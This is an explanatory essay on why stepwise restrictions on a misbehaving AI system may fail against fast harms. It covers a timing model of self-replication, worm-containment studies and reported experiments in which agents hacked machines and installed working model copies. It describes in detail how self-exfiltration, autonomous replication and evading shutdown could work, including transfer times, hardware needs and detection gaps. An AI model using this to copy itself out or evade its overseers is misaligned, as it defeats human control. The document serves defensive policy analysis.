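# Fast-moving AI harms that outrun incremental escalation of restrictions

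## Stepwise restrictions and the harms that may outpace them

In a graduated response, the developer of a misbehaving AI system, or a government, restricts the system in steps of rising severity, with full shutdown as the last step. This is sensible for most failures. A chatbot that gives a few users bad advice, for example, does not have to be shut down for everyone. But some harms may spread faster than anyone can work through the steps. The main candidates are an AI system that copies itself out of its developer's control, one that goes on making further copies, and a cyberattack that moves from machine to machine without human direction.

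Suppose a company's monitoring software detects an AI system sending large files from the company's computers to outside machines. The system may be copying itself out, or it may be running an unregistered backup. The company's response plan starts with closer monitoring. If the transfer is a backup, this step disrupts almost nothing and the staff soon confirm it. But if the system is copying itself, the copy finishes within the first hour, while the staff are still only monitoring, and every later step in the plan applies only to the version they still have.

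### What a developer can withdraw

A trained AI model is a file of learned numbers called weights. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. An agent is a model that acts through tools such as a command line or a browser, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text.

Many commercial models run only on computers that the developer owns or rents. Customers send requests to those computers but never receive the weights, so the developer can refuse a request, slow it down or switch the model off. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) set out one of the more detailed plans for such restrictions in *Deployment corrections*, and they limited it to models of this kind. They say the restrictions are largely unenforceable for models with public weights.

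An open-weight model is one whose weights its developer has published, so nobody can withdraw it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting risks as international and irreversible, and says users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. A leak has the same effect as publication. In a hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, thieves or insiders have leaked a strong model, and people use it against a second company's safety filters. The second company pulls its own product from the market during that day's emergency meeting, but can do nothing about the leaked model.

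### The usual steps, and what each leaves running

Published plans differ in detail but overlap a good deal. The order below runs from mild to severe and draws mostly on O'Brien and colleagues, who see the options more as tools to combine than as steps to take in order.

1. Closer monitoring. People or software read more of what goes into the model and what comes out. This stops nothing, and any harm under way continues.
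2. Blocking users. The developer shuts out an account, or a group of accounts, that it suspects of abuse. Everyone else keeps the model, and so does the abuser who opens a new account. If no user is behind the behaviour, the step has no target.
3. Rate limits. A cap on prompts or on calls to other software slows any harm that depends on volume, such as mass phishing. Tech Policy Press (2024) values the step because it buys time for analysis. A harm that needs only one successful action gets through anyway.
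4. Removing tools or features. The developer can take away web browsing, filter outputs, shorten the model's working memory or stop it from setting itself new sub-goals. An agent without tools is a chatbot again. Programs that it has already started on other machines keep running.
5. Restricting access to vetted users. Hospitals, emergency services and outside testers might keep access while everyone else loses it. The model still runs at full strength for those who remain, and an intruder who takes over a vetted account inherits that access.
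6. Pausing. Operators halt work for a while and can resume it. The scale varies: Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft with which an operator can stop one request, one session, one agent or a company's whole account. A pause on one agent leaves other agents running on the same model.
7. Withdrawing the model. Customers lose it altogether, and the developer may have to pull earlier versions too if they could share the fault. The company can still run the model internally.
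8. Locking the weights. The developer cuts power to the machines that host the model and puts the file out of reach, or destroys it. O'Brien and colleagues pair this with a moratorium: no redeployment until independent reviewers approve.

All eight steps act on copies that the developer controls, so none of them works against a copy on somebody else's machine. Even for the developer's own copies, there may be no single switch that shuts the system down, since, as Axios notes, powerful systems run across many computers at once.

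Governments could go further. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts measures into three classes by severity. Class 0 covers anything up to disrupting a single data centre, which includes all eight steps if the model is hosted at one site. Class 1 means shutting down cloud regions or parts of the network. Class 2 means switching off critical infrastructure, including power, and accepting catastrophic side effects to prevent something worse. Gruetzemacher expects a sharp jump between the first two classes, because an incident that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread beyond two or three. So if a developer misses its chance to stop a system locally, governments may be left with far more disruptive options.

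### Why responders go step by step

The argument for graduated response starts with the harm a shutdown does to people who have done nothing wrong. Products that other companies have built on the model stop working, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in certain industries this could cause serious economic damage or deaths. The developer also loses customers to competitors, who may be less careful. A targeted restriction spares most users and can exempt those who would suffer most. In one of the hypothetical cases, the company limits prompts per hour for everyone except customers such as emergency services and energy firms.

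These costs can affect whether a company acts at all. A company whose only tool is a shutdown will hesitate to use it on thin evidence, and early evidence is usually thin. O'Brien and colleagues present their range of milder options partly as a way to make precautionary action easier. They note that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many products to depend on it, but firms may be slower to withdraw a model on which thousands of other businesses rely. This may be the strongest argument for stepwise restrictions, since a shutdown can't prevent harm if companies are too reluctant to use it.

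False alarms are another reason to restrict in steps. If every alert could end in a shutdown, staff would either shut the system down constantly or learn to ignore alerts. O'Brien and colleagues propose a low threshold for gentle responses, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for shutdown.

Escalating slowly also gives defenders time to gather information. Security teams sometimes leave an intruder alone for a while to learn who it is, what it wants and how to keep it from coming back. An abrupt shutdown ends the observation and alerts the intruder. Mild restrictions are also easy to undo. A company can lift a mistaken rate limit in an afternoon, though in the hypothetical case the limit stays on for several months while investigators trace the culprits.

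Companies' plans and conduct mostly fit the pattern. Under the chipmaker NVIDIA's safety framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes at length, the company would reduce access when it detects misuse, and return to an earlier version or discontinue the model if the risk is significant. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a catalogue of responses to real incidents, lists restrictions on a system or feature separately from withdrawal from a market. When OpenAI was criticized for how ChatGPT handled users in distress, hardly anyone would have wanted a full shutdown. The company changed the chatbot's answers to personal questions and added reminders to take breaks, which the catalogue classes as restrictions.

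Gruetzemacher defends escalation even for the most alarming cases, in which an AI system is deliberately working against human control. The approach is modeled on the escalation ladder of nuclear strategy, a sequence of increasingly harsh measures with chances to stop along the way. Each step needs approval from a higher level of authority, and responders keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, so reversibility matters much less in these cases. For accidents, such as several AI systems driving one another into a runaway loop, Gruetzemacher prefers automatic circuit breakers like those that halt a stock exchange, because an accident, unlike an adversary, doesn't adapt to the response and ends once the connection is broken.

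### The assumption that the harm will wait

All of these arguments rest on the assumption that responders can still contain the harm while they try each step. Often they can, as the third hypothetical case in O'Brien and colleagues illustrates.

One week after release, a model with internet access begins to hijack other customers' requests to gain computing power for a task a user has set it. Between one and two in the morning, around 15% of answers have nothing to do with the question, and the share climbs towards 30% over the following hour. An automatic limit, set at 3% of unsatisfactory answers, cuts off everyone except a small group of essential users, who go on getting hijacked answers. By five o'clock, the security team works out that someone or something has broken in. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader consults the playbook and orders an emergency shutdown without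 further approval. The team discovers only afterwards that the model itself was the intruder.

The sequence of partial restriction, diagnosis and shutdown takes about four hours. It works because the model was trying to get more of the developer's computing power, so it had every reason to stay on the developer's machines. If it had spent those hours sending its weights elsewhere, the same shutdown at five o'clock would have switched off the original but not the copy. O'Brien and colleagues class weight exfiltration as irreversible, and they suggest automatic responses for cases where human intervention would be too slow.

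Gruetzemacher's scheme has more trouble with fast-moving harms. One of its four situations involving a hostile system is the "self-exfiltration window", a short, urgent phase when a capable system has just gained independence but has not yet set up spare copies. This is the best moment to act because the system still depends on computers that responders can identify. Yet the scheme assigns this situation to its escalating measures, whose lowest class begins with enhanced monitoring, rather than to its automatic ones. The scheme does not forbid starting at a higher class, and the lowest does include isolating the system. But someone has to recognize the window while it is open, and Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of scope, while conceding that some incidents could move faster than human decisions. Gruetzemacher does allow automatic circuit-breakers against hostile systems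 in extreme circumstances, but the example given is a rather late stage, when people have already lost much of their ability to contain anything.

The same assumption appears in laws on when companies must report incidents. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found that both the EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, mostly require reports only after harm occurs. Under SB 53, the theft or escape of a model's weights becomes a critical safety incident once it has led to death, injury or property damage. The developer may detect the loss of the weights but never learn of the damage, because it occurs on other people's systems. Gomez and colleagues propose that weight exfiltration and loss of developer control trigger escalation immediately, even without confirmed harm. They cite as precedent the World Health Organization's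 rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

### Four kinds of rogue behaviour

Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights to a computer its developer does not control. Autonomous replication means that an AI system sets up working copies of itself on new machines without human help. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports this in controlled tests. Either can happen without the other. A model might send its weights to a disk where nothing runs them, and an agent built on an open-weight model can replicate without exfiltrating anything, because its weights are already public. A worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine by itself, and it may or may not use AI.

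Loss of control is harder to define. Gruetzemacher uses the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), requires only that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites a policy practitioner who complained that the term covers a very wide spectrum, and on the loosest reading a chatbot that bypasses one of its own guardrails already qualifies. The safety organization Apollo Research addresses this by sorting events into three bands: deviation, for harm that falls short of national consequences; bounded loss of control, for severe damage that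 is difficult but possible to contain; and strict loss of control, which is permanent. The narrower definition from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suits the question of speed better because it depends on how hard it is to regain control. The report found that the abilities a model would need to undermine control had improved in tests, but the evidence was too weak to show whether they would lead to an actual loss of control.

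News coverage tends to conflate different types of rogue AI activity. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) separates four types and warns that without such distinctions people may overreact in some ways and underreact in others. Breaking in is gaining unauthorized access to somebody else's system, by technical means or by trickery, as human criminals have done for decades. Breaking out is an agent getting past the limits of the environment it runs in. Sourbut says both have already happened and uses the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, which came to a head in July 2026, as the running example. Sourbut calls the other two types, full escape and insider infiltration, hypothetical "but perhaps nearby". Full escape is the type closest to self-exfiltration. Insider infiltration is an AI system working against an organization from inside it.

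The distinction between breaking out and full escape matters most for a developer choosing among the eight steps. An agent that has broken out may do damage far away, but a pause or shutdown still stops the model behind it as long as its weights remain on the developer's machines. After a full escape, the escaped copy keeps running even if the developer locks its own copy of the weights. Insider infiltration would raise a different problem, because the suspected system might be involved in the monitoring that the first step depends on.

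## How response delays add up against a spreading harm

Whether a restriction stops a spreading harm depends a good deal on when it takes effect. The response delay is the time from the start of a harm to an effective countermeasure. It covers detecting the harm, understanding it, deciding what to do and doing it. A plan that escalates in steps repeats most of this work at every step while the harm keeps growing.

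### A simple timing model

The model below is an illustration with round numbers, not a forecast. Suppose an AI system is copying itself to new machines. There are N₀ copies at the start, and the number doubles every d hours. After t hours the number of copies is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d).

Responders can track down and shut off only so many copies. The containment limit, K, is the extent of spread beyond which the available countermeasures no longer stop the harm. The copies reach it at

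t* = d × log₂(K/N₀),

where the logarithm is simply the number of doublings needed to get from N₀ to K. Responders detect the harm at time T, and each step takes them s hours to decide on, apply and watch for a result. The number of steps that fit before the limit is

(t* − T)/s, rounded down.

This example starts with one copy and uses a doubling time of 50 minutes, a limit of 1,000 copies, detection after one hour and four hours per escalation step. The doubling time is close to what Air, Volkov and colleagues measured for one hop between machines in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). The other values are assumptions.

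Going from 1 copy to 1,000 takes almost ten doublings, so the copies reach the limit at about 8.3 hours. Only the first step ends before then, at hour 5, when there are 64 copies. If it fails, the second step ends at hour 9, when there are nearly 1,800. A direct stop at hour 1 would come when there are about 2 copies.

That direct stop requires approval beforehand. If people need four hours to agree on a shutdown and carry it out, the shutdown also happens at hour 5, when there are 64 copies, and is still in time. But there is time for only one step, so it has to be the shutdown. If the team spends those four hours on closer monitoring instead, a later shutdown will come too late.

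With a doubling time of one day, the same copies need about ten days to reach the limit, which leaves time for 59 steps. A developer could work through all eight steps of the previous section in 33 hours and would face two or three copies at the end. Many real cases may be similarly slow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes loss of control as most likely to emerge gradually. The main danger with a slow harm is that nobody notices it. If responders detect this one on day nine, there are already 512 copies and there is time for only five steps.

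### What changes the number of steps

Each row of the table changes one value in the 50-minute example.

| Change | Copies reach the limit after | Steps that fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 hours | 1 |
| Instant detection | 8.3 hours | 2 |
| Limit of 10,000 copies | 11.1 hours | 2 |
| Steps of 2 hours | 8.3 hours | 3 |
| Doubling every 25 minutes | 4.2 hours | 0 |
| Doubling every day | 10 days | 59 |

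Each hour cut from detection adds an hour to respond, but even perfect monitoring adds only one step here. Raising the containment limit tenfold allows only 3.3 more doublings, which take under three hours. Shakkottai and Srikant, in *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms*, derive the same relation for worms, with the time available growing only with the logarithm of the number of vulnerable machines. They also show that to detect a worm like Code-Red, which spread in 2001, within 1.4 hours, defenders would have to monitor about 28,000 of its 360,000 potential victims.

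The doubling time matters most because the time the copies take to reach the limit is proportional to it. With the other values unchanged, all eight steps fit if the copies take at least 3.3 hours to double. No step fits if they double in less than about 30 minutes, and if they double in less than 6 minutes, they pass the limit before anyone detects them. Because the count is rounded to whole steps, increasing the doubling time from 50 to 55 minutes would let two steps fit instead of one, so a planner shouldn't give much weight to that difference.

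Responders can control how long their own steps take, though seldom the doubling time. Four hours per step is about right for people who have to meet, decide and wait for data, but software can be much faster. *AIR* (2026) describes an automatic incident-response system for AI agents and times three stages separately: confirming that an incident has occurred, containing and repairing it, and writing a rule to prevent a repeat. Containment and repair typically took about as long as the agent's own work on the task. If each step in the example took ten minutes, 43 steps would fit in the available time, so the model is a stronger argument against slow steps than against responding in steps.

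### Harms that need no growth

Some harms, such as the loss of an AI model's weights, are complete after a single event, whether or not anyone makes a second copy. In this section's model of spread, the containment limit for such a harm is one outside copy, and the doubling time no longer matters. The time available to respond is the length of the event itself.

The time it takes to steal a model's weights is the size of the file divided by the speed of the outbound connection. Suppose the file is 1,000 gigabytes and the theft is detected after one hour. At one gigabyte per second, the transfer finishes in 17 minutes, well before detection. At ten megabytes per second, it takes almost 28 hours, which leaves time for six four-hour escalation steps.

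Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the company's model weights, which allow more time to detect a theft. Because the weights are such a large file, a thief must either move them slowly or cause unusual traffic, which security systems can then block. Anthropic called these controls preliminary and expected eventually to lower the limits enough that even a thief who had compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to finish before being detected.

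A cap on the total amount of outbound data would be stricter still. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method. A cap far enough below the size of the weights therefore prevents theft of the complete file even if responders are asleep. But the model's answers to paying customers also have to leave the data centre, so the paper proposes compressing them heavily. Text shrinks much more than weights do, so the cap can be tighter, and the most capable models could have the tightest one.

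Slowing a transfer of model weights works better than adding clean-up capacity does against a spreading harm. Cutting the transfer speed to a tenth gives responders ten times as long to act. But a late shutdown helps much less against a transfer, because it can't recover weights that have already left, whereas it may still spare many machines from a spreading harm.

If a stolen or escaped model starts to replicate, one kind of harm can lead to the other. The self-exfiltration window that Gruetzemacher describes falls between the two. Even stopping the model within that window may not be final, because if a hidden copy survived, responders would again have limited time to stop it.

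### Checking the model against a simulated worm

Network researchers studied a similar problem in 2003, when Moore, Shannon and colleagues asked in *Internet Quarantine* how quickly defenders would have to react to contain an internet worm. They based their simulation on the Code-Red worm, with 360,000 vulnerable machines among about 4.3 billion possible addresses. Each infected machine tries ten random addresses per second and instantly infects any vulnerable machine it reaches.

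The reaction time in the simulation covers detecting the worm, alerting every participant and switching on the defence. Moore and colleagues ran at least 100 simulations and measured the share of machines infected after 24 hours. They used the 95th percentile, an unusually bad outcome, because a defence designed for the average outbreak would fail regularly. Luck in the first infections makes a large difference. After four hours without a defence, the worm had infected 55% of the vulnerable machines on average, but 80% at the 95th percentile.

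Researchers simulated two defences against a computer worm. Blacklisting blocks traffic from each machine known to be infected. Content filtering recognizes the worm's code, so a single detection is enough to block every copy. The initial simulations assumed ideal conditions, with every machine on the internet taking part. To keep infections below 1%, filtering had to start within two hours of the outbreak, while blacklisting had to catch each machine within 20 minutes of its infection. For faster worms, filtering had to start within 18 minutes at 100 probes per second and within 2 minutes at 1,000 probes per second.

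The timing model's estimates are fairly close to the filtering results. Code-Red's probe rate implies a doubling time of about 14 minutes, so the infection would spread from one machine to 1% of the population in 2.7 hours, compared with two hours in the simulation. In the model, the two faster worms reach 10% infection, which Moore and colleagues still count as well contained, after 21 minutes and 2.1 minutes. The model's times are probably a little long because it follows an average outbreak rather than a bad one.

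The model has no equivalent of the blacklisting result. An infected machine finds a new victim about every 20 minutes. Defenders stop the worm if they block each machine sooner than that, but if they take longer they never catch up, however many machines they can block. The same would apply to responders who hunt down AI copies one at a time. In the 50-minute example, they would have to find each copy within about an hour of its creation, so four-hour steps would fail whatever the containment limit.

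Speed also can't make up for gaps in coverage. When Moore and colleagues placed filters only at the 100 largest internet providers, the filters covered 99.7% of the paths between vulnerable networks. A worm sending 100 probes per second still infected at least 18% of the machines, even if the filters reacted in under a second. With filters at half of the customer networks, defenders could not limit even the original Code-Red to 10% of machines. This weakens the case for the direct stop at hour 1. There are only about two copies to stop then, but someone has to be able to reach both, and one may be on a machine the developer doesn't control.

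### Where the model fails

Exponential growth doesn't last because infections slow as vulnerable machines run out, as in the equation Moore and colleagues use. Small networks may never show a clear exponential phase. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released an AI-driven worm in an isolated network of 33 machines. It spread at a roughly constant rate at first and then slowed. It took about five days to reach half of the network, long enough for 29 four-hour steps.

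Many attempts to copy also fail. In repeated container tests by Air and colleagues, one model succeeded in 19% of runs on the first hop, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. If every attempt takes 50 minutes and 19% succeed, the copies double only about every 3.3 hours, and all eight steps fit. At 6%, doubling takes about ten hours. This protection shrinks as models improve. At a success rate of 80%, the doubling time is back to about an hour.

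The model also ignores losses. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) borrows an equation from ecology in which the number of AI agents grows only if additions outpace losses, for instance from detection or expired access. If a fifth of attempts succeed and each success adds one copy, the population shrinks when responders remove just over a fifth of the copies in the time each copy takes to make one attempt. A fairly mild measure could be enough to do that.

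If agents help one another break into machines, their success rate rises with their number, so a small group may die out while a large group of the same agents grows. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's worked examples, a group of 16 agents shrinks, but any group larger than about 463 grows. Growth also speeds up past that point, so responders who assumed a fixed doubling time would be too optimistic. This is a toy model, and Crawley and Tanaka do not claim that any current population is near such a threshold.

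Defenders can repair machines while a worm spreads, but they have to be quick. After Code-Red, removing the flaw from most machines took sixteen days. According to Shakkottai and Srikant, a fixed set of servers handing out patches does little to stop a Code-Red-like worm. Even if each server can deliver 300 patches in the time one infection takes, the worm still infects about 200,000 machines within seven hours. If patched machines instead pass the patch on to others at just twice the worm's speed, the patch also spreads exponentially, so infections peak at around 1,000 and the outbreak is over in about five hours.

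A developer can also cap requests, remove tools and block accounts all at once, so that three measures take the time of one. This hurts more users, and the staff may not be able to tell which measure worked.

Finally, in the model, steps short of a full stop have no effect, but in practice many of them slow a harm down. Moore and colleagues note that if every machine limited how fast it contacts new ones, a worm might spread up to ten times more slowly, though still exponentially. If the first step in the worked example tripled the doubling time from hour 5 on, the 64 copies would need almost ten more hours to reach the limit, leaving time for two further steps.

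Zou, Gong and Towsley (2003), in *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense*, simulated a worm like Slammer, which infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. Their software cut off any machine that looked suspicious, then released it after ten seconds even if nobody had inspected it. Infected machines spent about two thirds of their time in quarantine, which cut the worm's rate of spread to a third. If staff also cleaned infected machines, quarantine could keep some worms from breaking out. The software also wrongly quarantined each healthy machine about twice a day, for ten seconds each time.

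## Self-exfiltration and autonomous replication

To keep operating after its developer switches it off, a model needs a working copy on a machine the developer doesn't control. The weights have to leave the developer's systems. The copy then needs hardware powerful enough to run it, money to rent that hardware unless it uses someone else's without permission, and software that turns the file of weights into a running model. It also has to keep running once the machine's owner or an investigator starts looking for it.

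In November 2024, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, described a "rogue replication" threat model. According to Air and colleagues, METR treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. At the time, the threat model mostly concerned future systems, because the leading models couldn't yet complete every step.

### What it costs to run elsewhere

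The difficulty of these steps depends largely on the model's size. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that some of the strongest commercial models may have more than five trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up the weights. At one byte per parameter, a five-trillion-parameter model would be a 5,000-gigabyte file. Sending it would take 83 minutes at one gigabyte per second and almost six days at ten megabytes per second. Holding it in memory would then require at least 63 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Renting those chips would cost between $3,800 and $6,000 a day at the prices Air and colleagues give for much smaller jobs.

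A small model is far easier to host. Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, runs on a single older data-centre chip that rents for one or two dollars an hour.

The most capable models would have the most trouble running outside a large data centre, while the models that could run almost anywhere are weaker. This offers some protection, but only while small models stay weak, and they are improving quickly. Breaking into machines, as AI-driven worms do, would let a model avoid renting computers, though each victim might notice.

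### Why the developer's restrictions stop working

Most of a developer's restrictions, such as rate limits, filters and account blocks, are software on the developer's own servers. A copy of the model on another machine runs without them, and the developer's staff can no longer review its output. The model's tendency to refuse harmful requests comes from training, so it is copied with the weights. But whoever holds the weights can train it away, and it may be inconsistent to begin with. In an experiment by Air and colleagues, the largest Qwen model tested refused in 62% of runs in the first round, none in the second and 78% in the third.

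A shutdown still works against an agent that has only broken out, in Sourbut's sense, because each of its actions depends on a reply from the developer's servers. Only the people who control the machine hosting an escaped copy can act against it, and they may not know it is there. If they find it, they will probably just wipe the machine.

### The first measurements

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which divides replication into four areas: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, deploying them on new hardware and persisting there. RepliBench reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a recent Anthropic model, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families. A task counted as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded, which is fair when the model can retry unnoticed but lenient when a failed attempt would raise an alarm.

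RepliBench scores each stage separately, which can overstate a model's ability to complete the whole process. A model that passes each of four stages 80% of the time completes all four in 41% of attempts. At 50% per stage, it completes all four in only 6%. These figures assume that the stages are independent and that the model gets one try at each, but they show why a model could do well on RepliBench and still be far from able to copy itself.

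Success rates in the institute's self-replication tests nevertheless rose quickly, from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. In tests by a Chinese team, Pan and colleagues, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters copied itself in 70% of attempts, but the team had given it direct access to the target machine. No one had yet shown a model breaking into a machine and then copying itself there.

### Palisade's chain of copies

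In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested whether an AI agent could break into another machine and set up a working copy of a model there. They put the agent on one machine and gave it a target on an isolated network, a second machine running a web application with one deliberate security flaw. The agent got a single written instruction and no human help after that. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered questions.

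The open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT have no access to theirs, so the researchers gave them the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, the largest of the Qwen models, to install instead. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes this set-up as a simulation of replication, which is about right. The set-up tests whether Claude can install a large model on a machine it has broken into. It omits the hardest part of a real escape for Claude, getting its own weights out of Anthropic.

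| Model | Weights it installed | Runs without a refusal | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 36 | 81% |
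| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 36 | 33% |

The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so its success rate falls to 15% when all runs are counted. Claude Opus 4.6 refused in 4 of 40 runs, and its success rate across all runs is 72%. The figures are also rough because each model had only a few dozen runs, and the tie at 33% between GPT-5.4 and the small Qwen model may be due to chance.

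The trend is harder to dismiss. All three Claude models gained full control of the target machine in nearly every run, so almost the whole rise from 6% to 81% in nine months came from getting better at moving a large file and making it run on an unfamiliar machine. The same step held back Qwen3.5-122B, which took over the target in 64% of its runs but produced a working copy in only 19%. Air and colleagues attribute most of these late failures to timeouts during the transfer or to the agent running out of working memory, rather than to a lack of ability, and better software around the model could fix both problems.

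In a separate test, Air and colleagues rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, each with a different flaw, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first. The model broke into the second machine, installed a copy of itself, passed on its original instruction and started the copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The researchers then stopped the chain, with the last copy working normally.

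In this one successful chain, each copy made only one more, so the growth was not yet exponential. Palisade has published a simulator that projects how agents would spread if they did as well on the real internet as in the tests. Its projections depend mostly on that assumption.

### Soft targets and heavy files

Security specialists objected that the test environments were too weakly defended. Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared them to "soft jelly" and expected far less alarming results in a company with even ordinary monitoring. Air and colleagues concede much of this. Their targets had no intrusion detection, no limits on traffic and only one flaw each, and they stored login details where real applications rarely keep them. The researchers also told the agent which machine to attack. On the open internet, it would first have to find a server that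 it could reach and break into and that had suitable chips, which few servers have. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main obstacle to replication in the wild, but they didn't test it.

Palisade replies that its experiment was the first to show that an agent could turn a break-in into a working copy of itself, and that the copy could repeat the process. It does not claim that the break-in itself was new. Other researchers are measuring how well models find and exploit flaws, and those abilities are improving independently of Palisade's work. I think this answers the charge that the experiment proved nothing, but not the doubt about speed.

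Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports a second objection, that the files are large enough to attract notice, along with doubts about the computing power a copy needs. The larger Qwen model is about 119 gigabytes, and in most office networks a transfer of that size to an unknown machine would stand out. Air and colleagues answer that the servers able to run such a model mostly belong to people who work with AI, where large model files and busy chips are routine. The agents also moved and configured the files differently from run to run, so defenders would have no fixed pattern to look for.

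Both sides have a point, and which matters more depends on who owns the machine. A hospital should catch the transfer if someone is monitoring its network. A cloud company that rents chips to AI start-ups probably won't catch it, or will also flag many innocent customers.

Air and colleagues add that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 figure from the security firm Mandiant, while each copy takes 30 to 60 minutes. The comparison is a little unfair because the ten days cover intrusions of every kind, including quiet ones, and few intruders generate a signal as obvious as 119 gigabytes of traffic. But even if defenders took only one day to notice this one, it would have time for about 27 hops.

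The experts in Live Science worry more about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar kinds of hacking than about an AI system acting on its own. That seems right for the near future. But the distinction matters less to the response than one might expect, because a copy that a criminal launched is just as far out of the developer's reach.

### Anthropic's television boxes

Palisade's copies needed data-centre chips, which limits where they can go and how many there can be. In October 2026, two Anthropic researchers asked whether replication was possible without such chips. Their paper, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), reports several separate experiments, which news coverage tended to conflate.

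Zhou and Freeman tested only the hardware, using 15 off-brand Android television boxes bought for about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, so they split the model across all 15. It ran at 0.39 tokens per second (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), so a 1,000-token reply would take about 43 minutes. The test shows that a fairly capable model can run on such devices. It doesn't show whether a model could copy itself onto them, because the researchers set it up themselves.

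In another experiment, a model with nine billion parameters had to install and run a second small model on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. Ordinary malware can't adapt to an unfamiliar device this way. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. If this holds outside the laboratory, a replicating population could get better at replicating without further training, and responders who extrapolated from its first few days would underestimate it.

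In the experiment that made the headlines, researchers placed an AI worm on one of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices, behind a firewall. They told it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. Of the open-weight models they tried, only GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. In the fifth it reached seven, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

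In the same report, GLM-5.2 installed a much smaller model, with eight billion parameters. As in Palisade's tests of Claude and GPT, a strong model did the hacking and installed a weaker one, and according to Zhou and Freeman's results, a model of that size couldn't yet have kept spreading on its own. True replication on cheap devices requires a model that is small enough to run on them and can spread by itself. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and that small replicators may be possible soon after.

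Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, was unimpressed. In remarks that Nolan quotes, he points out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the instructions told them to spread and that the target machines required no login. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, and even so it failed to show what the headline claimed. Zhou and Freeman largely accept these facts. Saxton (2026) notes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that they call the results an upper bound because of the missing login and write that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The disagreement is mostly about the forecast, which assumes that a trend will continue for a few more months.

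Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat less novel than it seems, and ordinary malware is a useful comparison. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, included more than two million at its peak, many of them television boxes. 华尔街见闻 reports the researchers' calculation that this many devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model at once, with the combined output of about 40 H100 chips. Renting 40 H100s costs $100 to $160 an hour. Two million hijacked devices are therefore nearly worthless as a source of computing power, but they are useful to a replicator because nobody can find and clean them all.

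Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to be slow, with a doubling time of days. If it doubled every three days, it would take a month to go from one infected device to 1,000 and about nine weeks to reach two million. In nine weeks, a developer could work through all eight steps of a graduated response many times over, but none would have any effect, because the weights are public and the copies run on devices in other people's homes. Even a slow harm can therefore outrun escalation if the available steps can't affect it.

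### What nobody has seen outside tests

No one has publicly documented a model copying its own weights out of its developer's systems and running elsewhere, or reported an AI system replicating across the internet on its own initiative. In the experiments by Palisade and Anthropic, people told the agents to spread, so the results concern what models can do and provide little evidence about what they would do unprompted.

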